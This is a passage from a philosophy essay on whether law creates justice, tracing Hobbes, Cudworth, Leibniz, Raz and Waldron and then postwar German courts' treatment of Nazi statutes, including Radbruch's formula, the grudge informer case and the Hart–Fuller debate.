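Nagel and the legal philosopher Liam Murphy had already answered that reply in *The Myth of Ownership* (2002). Suppose a lawyer earns 100,000 dollars and pays 30,000 in tax. She will probably say that the government took 30,000 of her dollars. Murphy and Nagel think she is wrong to start from her pre-tax income. Without a government there would be no courts, company law or stable currency, and without taxes there would be no government. So she could not earn 100,000 dollars in a modern market if nobody paid tax. In their view, she owns what a legitimate system of law leaves her after tax. Her pre-tax income is a figure used to calculate the tax and has no moral standing of its own.

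If Murphy and Nagel are right that law creates property, people have to judge a tax by whether the whole system of property and taxation is just, not by whether the tax takes equal amounts from people with equal pre-tax incomes or how large a share it takes from the rich. Hobbes also held that law creates property, and concluded that subjects can't complain of injustice when the sovereign takes it. But Murphy and Nagel think a legislature can create an unjust system of property, and they judge such systems by standards the legislature did not make.

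Michael Huemer, a libertarian philosopher, replies in *Is Taxation Theft?* (2017) with the example of a hermit who lives beyond the territory of any government. The hermit makes a spear, and a visitor takes it without asking. Most people would say the visitor stole it. If they are right, some property does not depend on law. Libertarians can also deny that a person who makes a gain possible may decide who gets it. A farmer may need a road that a builder maintains to sell her crop. The builder can fairly ask for payment, but maintaining the road doesn't make him the owner of the crop.

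The spear is a good counterexample to the claim that law creates all property, but it shows less about the lawyer's salary. A spear is a simple object used by its maker, and people can recognise his claim to it without a court. The lawyer's salary depends on rules about who may practise law, what companies may do and which contracts courts enforce. Different rules, none of them obviously natural, would have given her a different salary. But Murphy and Nagel move rather quickly from saying property is conventional to saying it is legal. Hume's farmers respected one another's fields before they had a government, so a tax on those fields would fall on something the government did not create.

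The two sides can agree about the confiscation, because even if law had created the families' titles, the legislature singled the families out by religion when it took their land. They disagree about a land tax that treats everyone alike. A libertarian will say that the government is taking part of each person's land and needs a strong justification. Murphy and Nagel will say that paying the tax was always one of the terms of ownership, and that the only question is whether those terms are fair.

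### Land without title deeds

Suppose that forty families have farmed and grazed a valley for five generations. They agree about who uses which slope, but they have no deeds. In the second generation, before any government had reached the region, armed strangers drove one family off its field. Much later a government took control of the valley, declared all unregistered land public, and leased it to a timber company without paying the families. The philosophers would judge these two events roughly as follows:

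| | Did the strangers do the family an injustice? | Did the government do the families an injustice? |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbes | No. Everyone had a right to the field. | No, though it may have been guilty of iniquity. |
| Aquinas | Yes, if people had settled by agreement who held which field. | Yes, if it put an unfair share of the burden on them. |
| Locke | Yes, because the family's labour had made the field its own. | Yes, because it took what was already theirs. |
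| Hume | Only if the strangers shared the convention of leaving possessions alone. | Probably, because long possession gives a title and the lease unsettles it. |
| Kant | Yes. The family had a provisional right. | Yes, if it ignored provisional rights that it should have confirmed or fairly settled. |
| Nagel | They violated basic rights by using violence, whoever owned the field. | Yes, if it could not justify the arrangement to the families as equal members. |

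Murphy and Nagel would add that nobody should assume that the families owned the valley, or that their lack of deeds left them with no claim to it. The government has to justify a system that recognizes paper titles and ignores a century of use.

In the table, Locke seems to protect the families best, but this depends on how they used the land. He treated uncultivated land in America as waste, so families who only grazed animals or hunted might have a weak claim against someone who came to farm it. Kant protects such people better, even though he holds that rights in the state of nature are only provisional. In §62, he considers herders and hunters who need large open regions to live, and says that settlers may not take their land by force. Settlers may live there only by a contract that does not take advantage of the inhabitants' ignorance. He rejects the excuse that force would civilise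 the inhabitants.

The reasons in the table's last column also affect what the government should do now. If Locke is right, the valley belonged to the families, so the government should give it back. For Aquinas, the wrong was making these families bear a burden that everyone should have shared, so fair compensation might be enough. Kant would want a public tribunal to hear the families' claims and draw the boundaries. Hume would want the government to act soon, because he thought long possession creates a title through its effect on people's feelings. His rule will begin to favour the timber company if it stays for five generations.

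## Why laws bind, and who decides when people disagree about justice

Kant would have sent the valley's families to a public tribunal. Suppose the tribunal rules against one family, which then asks why it has to accept the ruling. A clerk might cite a statute that requires people to obey the tribunal, but the family can then ask why it has to obey the statute. Anyone who thinks that law creates all duties of justice has trouble giving a final answer, because each answer seems to need another law to support it.

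Hobbes would reply that if the family may reject any ruling it considers unjust, so may the other thirty-nine families, and then the tribunal settles nothing. This problem of who decides is the best argument for the constitutive claim, while the best argument against it comes from asking why laws bind.

### Commanding people to obey

The classic statement of the critics' argument is in Ralph Cudworth's *A Treatise concerning Eternal and Immutable Morality*, published in 1731, more than forty years after he died. Cudworth noticed that laws command people to do things, or threaten them if they don't, but never command them to have a duty to obey. A law that people must obey their ruler would be pointless if they already had a duty to obey him. If they had no such duty, they would have no duty to obey this law either, so it could not give them one. Cudworth concluded that the duty to obey positive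 laws is "Older than all Laws".

The argument can be set out as follows:

1. Every duty of justice exists because someone has commanded it.
2. A command creates a duty only for people who already have a duty to obey the person who gives it.
3. The duty to obey that person is itself a duty of justice.
4. So, by 1, someone must have commanded people to obey him.
5. If he commanded it himself, then by 2 they already had the duty that his command was meant to create.
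6. If someone else commanded it, they must already have had a duty to obey that other person, and the same question arises again.
7. So if people have any duties of justice, at least one of them does not come from a command.

An endless chain of commanders would avoid the conclusion, but nobody believes in one.

Cudworth accepted that commands change what people ought to do, and he explained how by comparing them with promises. If I promise to spend Tuesday mending your roof, I now have a duty to mend it, because doing so falls under a duty I already had, to keep my word. In the same way, a harmless act becomes a duty when a rightful ruler commands it. If a stranger orders me to mend your roof, I have no duty to do it, even if he wants it as much as a king would. So the duty can't come from the will of the person giving the order.

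He first gives a weaker argument. He says that things are white by whiteness and triangular by having three angles, and that even God could not make a thing white by willing it without giving it that nature. Justice also has a nature, he argues, so no will can make a thing just. But some things by their nature depend on a decision. A banknote is legal tender because the state says it is, and Hobbes could say that being just is like being legal tender. His regress argument avoids this reply because there he grants that commands can create duties and asks what else must be true for them to do so.

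Samuel Clarke, an English clergyman, applied the regress to covenants in his 1705 lectures. If nothing is unjust before people make a covenant, he asked, what obliges them to keep it? On Hobbes's view, a man in the state of nature who kills his neighbour on a whim does him no injustice. Clarke could not see why breaking a promise should be a worse crime than that killing merely because nobody had promised not to kill. He added that people covenant to prevent general slaughter, so slaughter must have been wrong before they covenanted. Hobbes can partly accept this last point, since he thought slaughter was bad for everyone, though he would not call it unjust. The question about promises is harder for him because his account of justice depends on them.

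In 1706 Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, a German philosopher trained in law, made a similar charge against Samuel Pufendorf, a natural law theorist who derived duties from a superior's command. A modern edition of Pufendorf's *The Whole Duty of Man According to the Law of Nature* includes the attack, with replies by Jean Barbeyrac, Pufendorf's French translator. Pufendorf had said that a superior needs both just grounds for demanding obedience and the strength to punish. Leibniz called this circular, because the superior's will is supposed to create justice, but he needs a just claim before he can be anyone's superior.

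### The Euthyphro question

Leibniz had approached the subject differently in an essay of about 1703, which Celi Hirata has translated into Portuguese as *Meditação sobre a noção comum de justiça* (2024). It opens with a version of the question Socrates asks in Plato's *Euthyphro*, whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. Leibniz asks whether God wills what is just because it is just, or whether it is just because God wills it. He chooses the first answer. If the second were true, he says, nobody would have a reason to praise God for his justice, since calling God's acts just would add nothing to saying that he did them. The acts of a powerful and malicious spirit would also be just if it ruled the world. Clarke cites the *Euthyphro* too and chooses the same answer as Leibniz.

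Leibniz then turns to human rulers and accuses Hobbes of holding nearly the same view as Thrasymachus. He says that if justice were whatever pleases the powerful, no supreme court could give an unjust sentence. He compares two tyrants of Syracuse, father and son, both called Dionysius. The father was crueller but stayed in power, while the son lost his throne and became a schoolmaster in Corinth. Nobody thinks the father's acts were more just because he kept his throne. The accusation is a little unfair to Hobbes, who bases a king's right on covenants and not on success, though he does base God's right on power.

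Leibniz thought that people make justice depend on power partly because they confuse right with law. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz*, he almost always used the Latin word *lex* for enacted laws and *jus* for the general principles of right. He says it would be a contradiction for right to be unjust, but a law can easily be, because whoever has the power to make it may lack wisdom or good will.

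The Euthyphro question and the regress are separate arguments. The Euthyphro question concerns what a ruler might command, and someone can answer it by accepting that even monstrous commands would be just. That answer does not resolve the regress, which concerns the ruler's right to command at all.

### How Hobbes can reply

Hobbes knew about the difficulty. In *De Cive*, he wrote that a prince who made a law against rebellion would achieve nothing, because no law has force unless subjects already have a duty to obey. In chapter 30 of *Leviathan*, he says that a law against rebellion binds people only because the law of nature forbids them to break faith. This is very close to Cudworth's view, although Cudworth lists Hobbes among his opponents.

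Hobbes's most natural reply is that the duty to obey comes from his third law of nature, which tells people to keep their covenants. This denies premise 1, because no sovereign enacted the laws of nature. It ends the regress, but it means that at least one duty of justice does not come from positive law. The Pomona College handout lists three ways to read Hobbes. On the first, there are no moral obligations, only power. On the second, the state's power creates moral obligations. On the third, they exist before the state but are seldom safe to act on without it. This reply commits him to the third reading.

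The reply also shows that Hobbes's argument need not be circular. Subjects must obey the law because they promised to, and they must keep the promise because of a principle the sovereign did not make. His claim that covenants need a power to enforce them seems to make the argument circular again, because the covenant that sets up the sovereign would need a sovereign to make it valid. He can answer that the covenant and the power come into being together, so nobody has to perform first without protection, but this doesn't explain why a promise creates a duty.

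Clarke also objected that if one law of nature binds without a sovereign, the others should too, because reason supports fairness and kindness on the same grounds as keeping promises. Hobbes can answer that they do bind, but that breaking them is iniquity, not injustice.

Some readers take Hobbes to mean that the laws of nature bind because God commands them. This keeps premise 1 but leaves open why people must obey God. In chapter 31, Hobbes answers that God's right to rule comes from his irresistible power. This denies premise 2, since a power that nobody can resist would need no earlier duty to support it. Leibniz replied that what someone can do differs from what he ought to do. The answer also can't be extended to kings, because their power depends on people who choose to obey. In *Behemoth*, his history of the English Civil War, Hobbes asks what could force people to obey the laws if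 they did not know their duty and, if the answer is an army, what would force the army.

He could also rely on consent alone. On this reply, subjects bound themselves by promising to obey, so their duty came from their own will and not from anyone's command. This denies premise 1 but keeps something like it, because all duties of justice would still come from acts of will. Cudworth had anticipated this reply. A promise to keep my promises is useless unless promises already bind me, just as a command to obey commands is useless unless I already have to obey. Cudworth says that the "Words and Breath" of a person who covenants have no power to oblige him, and Hobbes uses almost the same phrase in chapter 18 when he says that covenants have no force without the public sword. They agree that words alone don't bind people, but the threat of force only gives people a reason to fear breaking their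 word and can't explain why breaking it wrongs anyone. Hobbes's comparison of injustice with self-contradiction doesn't explain this either, since someone who changes his mind does not contradict himself.

Finally, Hobbes could deny premise 3 and say that the duty to obey rests on self-preservation, not justice. People should obey because disobedience leads to war, in which they will probably die. Hobbes would concede the most with this reply, because it gives anyone who could safely disobey no reason to obey, which was the Foole's point. It also gives people no ground to complain when a neighbour disobeys, since someone who takes a foolish risk with his own life hasn't thereby wronged them.

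In the second part of his essay, printed in French as *Sur la notion commune de la justice*, Leibniz argues that we owe one another more than safety requires. He imagines an immortal and invincible man who has nothing to fear or hope for from us. If justice rests on self-preservation, this man may do what he likes to us, and Leibniz says Hobbes would accept that. Leibniz had also read of a man in the East Indies who escaped an elephant because someone in a nearby house beat a drum and stopped it. He thinks that if the man in danger had begged for the drum and the other had refused out of sheer inhumanity, the man would have had a right to complain. If so, the right can't have come from any threat he posed, because a man about to be trampled isn't a threat.

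### What the regress leaves open

Barbeyrac objects to Leibniz that if commands can't create duties on their own, he does not see how the nature of things could. If a division of goods is equal, he says, we are committed only to recognising that it is equal. Reason can't oblige us to carry out the division either, because our reason is only ourselves, and nobody can bind himself with an obligation that he can cancel whenever he likes. Barbeyrac compares this to a debtor who inherits his creditor's estate and so no longer owes anything. He concludes that duties need a superior, and that the superior is God, whose right to limit our freedom is clear to anyone with a true idea of him.

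The conclusion has the fault that Cudworth identified, because it relies on a right that nobody commanded people to respect. The objection is stronger, since a person may see that a division is fair and still ask why he has to make it. Cudworth and Clarke would answer that someone who sees that he owes something to another person already sees why he should hand it over. They can add that "Why must I do what I owe?" has no informative answer, unlike "Why must I do what this man commands?", which might be answered by "Because I promised to." This won't persuade a determined sceptic, but the regress argument requires only that explanations of duty end somewhere other than in a command. They might end in nature, God's goodness, or a convention of the kind Hume described.

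The regress therefore refutes the widest form of the constitutive claim, but it does not establish natural law. Someone could still hold that people have exactly one natural duty of justice, to obey the sovereign in everything, and that law creates all the others. This narrower claim avoids the regress, and it still implies that the statute confiscating the minority's houses and shops is just. But its defenders have to explain why people have that one duty, and the explanation will probably limit it. If people must obey because obedience keeps them safe, they have much less reason to obey a government that is killing them. If they must obey in return for a fair share of the law's protection, the families who lost their shops can say they never received a fair share.

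### Hobbes's arbitrator

Hobbes's best argument for the sovereign's authority is that people disagree. In chapter 5 of *Leviathan*, he observes that people who argue all appeal to right reason, but each means his own. He compares this to a card player who, after trumps have been chosen, insists on using the suit he holds most of as trumps. If two people can't agree and no natural standard shows whose reasoning is correct, they can accept an arbitrator's decision, come to blows, or leave the question undecided.

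Hobbes's argument holds even if people are not wicked. In chapter 17, he compares people with bees and ants, which live together peacefully without a government. One difference is that bees do not reason, so no bee believes it could run the hive better. Many people think they are wiser than the rest and try to reform the state in opposite directions, and their sincerity makes them harder to reconcile. The same problem would arise if subjects could accuse their ruler of breaking an agreement with them. Hobbes says that without a judge to decide the dispute, it would again be settled by force.

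One of his laws of nature therefore requires people in a dispute to submit it to an arbitrator. This supports the practical claim that people should act on the arbitrator's decision even if they think it mistaken. To support the constitutive claim, Hobbes would also have to show that no answer was correct before the arbitrator gave hers. His comparison of reason to arithmetic in chapter 5 counts against that. He says that reason, like arithmetic, is always right, but that even the best accountants make mistakes and that many people's approval doesn't make a sum correct. Two merchants who get different totals can agree to accept a third merchant's figure, but that figure can still be wrong.

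Disagreement about hard cases of justice doesn't show that clear cases have no answer. Clarke pointed out that a painter can shade red into blue so gradually that nobody can say where one ends and the other begins, but red and blue are still different colours. He was replying to the objection that justice is unlike arithmetic because people who disagree about justice have no way to check the answer. The arbitrator also needs a standard that doesn't depend on her decision. If her decision alone made one side right, she could not try to decide correctly, because there would be no correct answer until she had decided.

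### A stream that moved

Suppose the deeds to two farms make a stream the boundary between them. The stream has since moved forty metres east, so a strip of meadow that was on its eastern side is now on its western side. In English and American law, the boundary generally follows a stream that shifts gradually but stays where it was if the stream changes course suddenly. Hall, who owns the western farm, says the stream shifted gradually over thirty years. Moss, who owns the eastern one, says it moved in a single night's flood. The court hears from several elderly neighbours, believes Hall's witnesses, and awards him the strip. Moss appeals and loses. Five years later, when she can no longer appeal, someone finds two dated photographs showing that the stream moved overnight.

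The verdict was final because no further court would hear the case and the police would remove Moss's sheep if she put them on the strip. It was also wrong under the rule the court applied. Moss may still have a duty to leave the fence alone, since boundaries would never be settled if everyone who lost a case but was sure of being right could move them.

Hobbes can agree with nearly all of this. In chapter 26 of *Leviathan*, he says that every judge, including the sovereign, may err about equity, and that a judge who sees his mistake must decide the next case differently. A judge's sentence is law only for the parties to that case. Hobbes describes an innocent man who flees a capital charge because he fears a corrupt court. The man is later caught and acquitted, but he loses his goods for having fled. Hobbes calls this a plain condemnation of the innocent, however many judges have ruled that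 way before.

The difference between the practical and constitutive claims is clearer if we suppose that Hall saw the flood and lied about it. If the verdict made the strip his in justice, he may keep it with a clear conscience, though perhaps he should regret the lie. If the verdict only settled how everyone should behave, it gives Moss a reason to leave the fence alone, but it gives Hall no reason to keep land he knows is hers. Most people would say he ought to give it back, even if no court would order him to.

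Hart illustrated the distinction with a scorer in a game. An official scorer's rulings are final, and players can't play if they dispute every one. But the scorer is trying to apply the scoring rule and can get it wrong. Hart contrasted this with a game he called "scorer's discretion", whose only rule is that the score is whatever the scorer says it is. Under the constitutive claim, justice works like this second game, in which the scorer can't make a mistake and players can't tell from the rules whether they have scored.

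So far, the court has made a mistake by the law's own standard, which a defender of the constitutive claim can accept. Suppose instead that the court applies the law correctly, but a statute awards any disputed land to whichever owner belongs to the majority religion, as Hall does. Moss can no longer say that the court misapplied the law, but she can still complain that something due to her has gone to Hall. To reject that complaint, a defender of the constitutive claim has to say that a legislature can't make the kind of mistake a court can. The need for a final decision doesn't support this, because the court's mistaken decision was final too.

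In some disputes, though, the decision does make the result just. If the flood had destroyed the deeds and nobody remembered the old boundary, neither farmer would have a better claim. Hobbes's laws of nature require people to draw lots for things they can neither divide nor share. If Moss and Hall drew lots and Hall won, the strip would be justly his because of the draw. The constitutive claim is correct in this case, and Aquinas thought it was correct wherever natural law leaves a detail open.

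### When the ruler is a party

Locke accepts much of Hobbes's case for an arbitrator. In the *Second Treatise of Government*, he says that people in the state of nature judge their own disputes badly because they favour themselves and their friends. They need a settled law, an impartial judge and someone to enforce the judge's decisions. But Locke argues that a subject of an absolute monarch has no impartial judge when the dispute is with the monarch. Suppose the western farm belongs to the king. Moss can't appeal to anyone else, because the king decides what the law is and whether he has kept it. Locke concludes that an absolute ruler is still in the state of nature with his subjects, and he compares people who accept such a ruler for protection from one another to people who guard against polecats and foxes by letting lions eat them.

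The objection is especially awkward for Hobbes because he holds, as a law of nature, that nobody is a fit arbitrator in his own cause. He can answer that the sovereign isn't a party to the dispute, since subjects have authorised whatever the sovereign does. But that authorisation doesn't make the sovereign impartial about Moss's meadow, and she needs an impartial judge.

Hobbes has a better answer in chapter 29. He says that anyone who puts the laws above the sovereign also puts a judge there to enforce them, and that judge becomes the new sovereign. Controlling the new sovereign would take a third, and so on without end. This shows that someone must have the final say on each question, but not that the same person or assembly must have it on every question. A constitution can let a court decide whether the government may take Moss's land, a legislature decide how much tax she pays, and the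 voters decide who sits in the legislature. Hobbes thought that belief in this kind of divided power had caused the English Civil War. The United States, which divides power this way, did fight a civil war in the 1860s, but many other countries with divided powers have been peaceful for generations.

Locke's theory also has a difficulty, because someone has to judge whether rulers have betrayed their trust when the people accuse them of it. Locke says that the people shall judge, and that if the ruler refuses to accept this, they can only "appeal to heaven", by which he means fight. Hobbes would object that this leaves the question to be settled by force. Locke admits this but thinks the danger is small, because people put up with many bad laws before they rebel. He does not show how to settle such disputes peacefully, but Hobbes's solution is not impartial, since it lets the accused ruler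 decide.

### Better judgement or an equal vote

In *The Problem of Authority*, the Israeli legal philosopher Joseph Raz asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. He called his answer the service conception because it holds that authorities exist to serve the people they direct. On this view, an authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to those people. It normally has authority over them if they would act on those reasons better by following its directives than by following their own judgement. If so, they should treat a directive as replacing their own view, not as one more thing to weigh.

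Suppose the stream case had gone to a panel of surveyors who are right about nine boundaries in ten, while farmers are right about their own only half the time. Moss will do better to accept the panel's rulings, even those that seem wrong to her, because she can't reliably tell which ones are wrong. The panel deserves its authority because it usually finds the right boundary, so there must be a right boundary to find. Raz's theory therefore supports the practical claim but contradicts the idea that rulings always create the right answer.

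On this theory, a government's authority can vary from person to person and from subject to subject. Raz thought a villager who had spent his life beside a river might not be subject to the government's authority on how to conserve it. The legislature that confiscated the shops had no authority on that matter over the families who owned them, because following its directive did not help them do anything they already had reason to do.

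*Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* argues that Raz's test does not capture when a democratic government is legitimate. One reason to agree is that a committee of experts might pass the test more easily than an elected parliament, but few people think this would entitle the experts to take over. *The Arbitration Conception of Authority, Law as Integrity and Normative Positivism* proposes that the law resembles an arbitrator more than a service. Raz also used arbitrators as an example, but his theory requires them to have good judgement. People who have to stop fighting may have a reason to accept a decision even from an arbitrator no wiser than they are.

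The criticism closest to Hobbes concerns what people can know. Raz holds that people must be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate. Placani criticises this condition in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*. This matters to Moss and Hall because people who disagree about a boundary may also disagree about whose judgement to trust. If Moss believes that the surveyors favour large farms, appealing to their superior judgement will not settle the dispute.

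In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that politics exists because people need a common course of action but disagree about what it should be. People who disagree about abortion or taxation are mostly sincere, and none of them can prove their case to the others, but they still need one law. Waldron thinks they should decide by majority vote, because it gives each person's view as much weight as possible without giving anyone else's less. A law passed this way deserves some respect even from people who voted against it, because it lets people act together without pretending to agree. Some writers argue on similar grounds that law should settle how AI systems behave.

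Waldron does not think voting makes the winning side right. He says his argument works whether or not there are objective truths about justice, because people would disagree about those truths even if they existed. A voter who loses can accept the law, go on believing it is unjust, and campaign to repeal it. If the vote had made the law just, her belief would be mistaken.

A minority may object that majority rule makes the majority a judge in its own case, which was Locke's complaint about kings. Waldron replied in a later article that every system gives someone the last word, and that supreme courts also decide by majority vote, with far fewer voters. He also limited his argument to societies where most people care about individual and minority rights and disagree in good faith about what those rights are. A society whose legislature takes the houses and shops of a religious minority is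 unlikely to meet that condition, so his argument gives that minority little reason to respect the vote.

It also depends on the principle that each person's view deserves equal weight, which no vote created. A majority could vote to adopt that principle, but someone who doubted that majorities could bind him would have no reason to accept the result.

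## Courts faced with wicked laws

In November 1945, the Wiesbaden Municipal Court held that the Nazi statutes forfeiting Jewish property to the state conflicted with natural law and had been void from the moment of their enactment. Under this ruling, the owners had never lost their property, and anyone who bought it from the state had bought it from a seller that didn't own it. A judge who believed that positive law determines what is just could also have returned the property once a new statute required it, but he would have had to say that the state had been its rightful owner until then.

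### Radbruch's formula

Radbruch (1946) refers to the Wiesbaden ruling at the start of *Statutory Lawlessness and Supra-Statutory Law*. A former minister of justice, he had held a largely positivist view of law before the Nazis took power. In the essay, he complained that the principle "a law is a law" had left German lawyers defenceless against arbitrary and criminal statutes. He argued that the power to force people to obey does not create an obligation to do so.

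He thought that law should provide legal certainty and justice as well as serving the public benefit, which he ranked last. Certainty is partly a matter of justice, because it is unfair to apply a rule one way today and another way tomorrow. A judge who has to apply an unjust statute therefore faces "a conflict of justice with itself". Radbruch resolved the conflict with what lawyers now call his formula:

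1. **Intolerable injustice.** Enacted law with power behind it takes precedence even if it is unjust and fails to benefit the people, unless its conflict with justice "reaches such an intolerable degree" that judges have to put justice first and treat the statute as "flawed law".
2. **Betrayal of equality.** Where there is "not even an attempt at justice", and lawmakers deliberately betray equality, "the core of justice", the statute is not merely flawed law but "lacks completely the very nature of law".

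The formula keeps a strong presumption in favour of enacted law. A land tax that falls unfairly on farmers is still law, and a judge must apply it, because people can plan around a bad statute, but not if each judge enforces only the laws he approves of. Radbruch warned of "frightful dangers for legal certainty" in denying that duly enacted statutes are law. He wanted only a higher court or the legislature to have the power to do so, so the local court in Wiesbaden had already gone further than he advised. He literally accepted the maxim that an unjust law is no law, but only for extreme cases.

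He admitted that nobody could draw a sharp line around intolerable injustice, but thought the test of equality was perfectly clear. His evidence was that the Nazis had rejected equality openly. In 1932 a court condemned five storm troopers to death for murdering a Communist, and the party's ideologue Alfred Rosenberg protested that murders are not alike and that patriotic killers deserve different treatment. Most legislators are less open about their aims. The statute that confiscated the minority's property fails the test if the legislators meant to deny the families equal standing, but they might say they were recovering wealth that the minority had gained unfairly. A judge would then have to decide whether they had been trying, however badly, to do justice.

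The formula also leaves open whom to punish. A clerk named Puttfarken had informed on a merchant, Göttig, for writing on a lavatory wall that Hitler was a mass murderer and to blame for the war. A court sentenced Göttig to death for this and for listening to foreign radio, and he was executed. After the war a court in Thuringia sentenced Puttfarken to life imprisonment as an accomplice to murder, which implied that Göttig's judges were murderers. Radbruch was less sure that they were. He said judges are guilty only if they meant to pervert the law, and judges trained to recognise only statutes as law may not have meant to. Even if they did, they could plead that refusing would have put their own lives at risk. He called this a painful defence, because he thought a judge should be ready to die for justice. He was equally cautious about convicting an executioner's assistant who had taken part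 in 931 executions, since it isn't an executioner's job to check whether a sentence is legal.

The prosecutor in the Puttfarken case had said that scruples about legal form must not obscure plain facts. Radbruch answered that after twelve years without legal certainty, Germans needed those scruples more than ever.

### The informer and her husband

The most famous of the informer cases began in 1944, when a German soldier spent a single day at home with his wife. The Harvard law professor Fuller (1958) recounts in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* that the husband criticised Hitler and said it was too bad that the July attempt to assassinate him had failed. His wife, who wanted to be rid of him, reported his remarks to the local party leader. A military court sentenced the husband to death, but after a short time in prison he returned to the front. In 1949 prosecutors charged the wife under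 the Criminal Code of 1871 with unlawfully depriving him of his liberty. She replied that he had committed a crime and she had merely brought him to justice.

In 1958, Hart presented the outcome as a regrettable application of Radbruch's ideas. On his account, the appeal court in Bamberg convicted the wife by declaring the Nazi statute had no legal force because it offended the "sense of justice of all decent human beings".

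Two years later the legal scholar H. O. Pappe pointed out that the court had not done this. According to Dyzenhaus's *The Grudge Informer Case Revisited*, the trial court had acquitted the wife because the court-martial had lawfully convicted her husband. The Bamberg judges agreed that the court-martial had acted lawfully, since it had a duty to apply the statutes. But the wife had no duty to report anything. She had used the court-martial as her instrument, knowing that it would send her husband to prison for at least a year and might have him killed. The judges accepted that a statute could in theory be void for violating natural law, but held that these statutes were not, because they only required people to keep quiet and did not command anyone to do wrong. The phrase about decent human beings described her informing, not the statutes.

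In a footnote to a later reprint, Hart accepted the correction and said that readers could treat his version as hypothetical. Gross (2021) still repeats the mistake, reporting that the court condemned the Nazi laws themselves.

The court's actual reasoning has its own problems. It holds, strangely, that the wife unlawfully imprisoned her husband through a court that acted lawfully. It also makes her guilt depend on a detail of Nazi legislation, because she would have had a defence if the statutes had ordered citizens to inform on one another. Dyzenhaus calls the argument contrived and thinks the judges were determined to convict her without incriminating the court-martial.

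In 1952 West Germany's highest criminal court took a better approach in a very similar case. It overturned the informer's acquittal and sent the case back to be decided again, holding that the court-martial had broken the law. The statute covered only public remarks. Nazi courts had stretched "public" to include the smallest private circle, but a speaker still had to expect that others might repeat what he said, and a husband doesn't normally expect this of his wife. The death penalty was also out of all proportion to a conversation at home. The informer was therefore an accessory to an illegal act. She could hardly claim to have trusted the court-martial, since she testified even after its presiding judge warned her that her husband faced death and that there would probably not be enough proof without her sworn evidence.

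Neither court struck down a Nazi statute, so the standard example of judges using natural law to defeat a wicked statute is not actually an example of it. The Bamberg judges did accept, however, that a worse statute might have been void.

### Hart's statute and Fuller's reply

Hart's argument survives the correction, because it concerns what a state should do when a valid law really does protect the informer. He thought there were two honest choices. One was to let her go. The other was to pass a "frankly retrospective law" and punish her under it. Retroactive punishment sacrifices a precious principle, that the state should not punish people for what was legal when they did it, but a legislature that passes such a law at least admits to the sacrifice. A court that declares the old statute void hides it. (Hobbes would have objected to Hart's statute. In chapter 27 of *Leviathan* he says that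 no later law can make an act a crime, but he adds that if the act broke the law of nature, that law was already there.)

Hart also thought Radbruch attached too much importance to whether a rule is valid law, as if that settled whether to obey it. People can say that a law is too evil to be obeyed, and everyone will understand them. If they say instead that the evil rule isn't law, many listeners will disagree, and the argument will turn to the definition of law before anyone has discussed the evil.

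Fuller replied that a retroactive statute against informers would also have to treat the Nazi laws as void, at least for its own purposes, so the only question left was "who should do the dirty work, the courts or the legislature". He added that Germans might have taken their own revenge on informers while waiting for a statute. Pomona College teaching notes argue that Fuller misread Hart on whether he endorsed retroactive legislation. Hart's wording leaves this open, since he says only how the woman must be punished if she is to be punished at all.

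Fuller mainly objected that Hart had assumed Nazi law differed from English law only in its aims. Fuller imagined a selfish monarch who forgets his own commands, so he punishes people who obeyed him and rewards people who didn't. Even to get what he wants, the monarch has to connect his punishments with his orders and make the orders clear enough to follow. Fuller called such requirements the inner morality of law. A government can meet them more or less well, and one that fails badly enough no longer has a legal system.

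Fuller thought the Nazis had failed in this way. In the summer of 1934 Hitler had more than seventy members of his own party killed, and on 3 July his cabinet passed a law declaring the killings legal. A secret enactment reportedly authorised the mass killings in the concentration camps. Courts ignored the wording of statutes, including Nazi ones, whenever a careful reading might have displeased the party. The two statutes used against the soldier were also flawed as law. One prescribed death for people who "publicly" undermined the will to fight, but the courts generally disregarded that word. The other punished malicious private remarks only if the speaker should have realised that they would reach the public, and it provided for prison, not death. Fuller observed that if the wife's report made her husband's remarks public, then no remark is private.

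On Fuller's view, a judge could refuse to recognise the worst Nazi decrees because of defects in their form, without appealing to a higher law. Fuller distrusted the phrase "higher law" and suspected that Radbruch used it because of positivism's influence. He reasoned that a lawyer taught that only law can override law will look for a higher law when he needs to avoid applying a statute.

The obvious objection to Fuller is that a wicked government can respect legal form. Hart pointed out that officials might apply hideously oppressive laws with "the most pedantic impartiality", even in a society that kept slaves. The legislature that confiscated the minority's property published a clear statute in advance, and officials followed it. Fuller's requirements would have protected the families from secret decrees and lawless officials, but not from this confiscation. Fuller replied that under Hitler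 legal form had decayed most where the government's aims were most odious, and hardly at all in ordinary private law, and he doubted that this was an accident. It probably wasn't, since governments that want to terrorise people gain from being unpredictable, but a government that only wants to take their property may do better with a clear statute and an accurate land registry.

In *Positivism and Legality*, Waldron (2008) argues that Hart never gave Fuller a clear answer about principles of legality such as clarity and generality. Hart treats them as necessary for law in some places but not in others, and he is equally undecided about whether they have any moral significance.

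Hart's own advice is also harder for judges to follow than for citizens. On his theory, judges keep a legal system going by applying whatever meets its rule of recognition. A citizen can call a valid law too evil to obey, but Dyzenhaus argues that a judge who refuses to apply one merely because it is immoral has stopped acting as a judge. Mertens (2002), in *Radbruch and Hart on the Grudge Informer*, makes the related complaint that Hart did not address the position of judges, which was Radbruch's main concern. One could rightly reply for Hart that a judge is also a person, who can resign, or refuse and accept the consequences. But this helps only a judge serving under the wicked government. It doesn't tell a judge in 1949 how to decide the case before her if the legislature has passed no new law.

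Fuller and Dyzenhaus disagree about strict readings of Nazi statutes, such as the court's 1952 reading. Fuller thought it odd for postwar judges to interpret Nazi laws by their own standards. Dyzenhaus answers that the standards weren't new. Most German criminal law predated Hitler and remained in force under him, so the court-martial had a duty to respect it in 1944.

All these writers believed the informer had done wrong, so they disagreed about which laws are valid and who should correct them. Someone who makes the constitutive claim disagrees more radically with all of them. If a valid statute had ordered the wife to inform, he would have to say that she did her husband no injustice and that keeping his secret would have been unjust.

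### The shootings at the Berlin Wall

German judges faced the same questions again after 1990. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Streletz, Kessler and Krenz v. Germany* (2001), about two and a half million people left East Germany for the West between 1949 and 1961, when the government built the Berlin Wall to stop others from leaving. West German prosecutors counted 264 deaths at the border, and one private group counted 938. Border guards had orders to arrest "border violators" or, if necessary, "annihilate" them.

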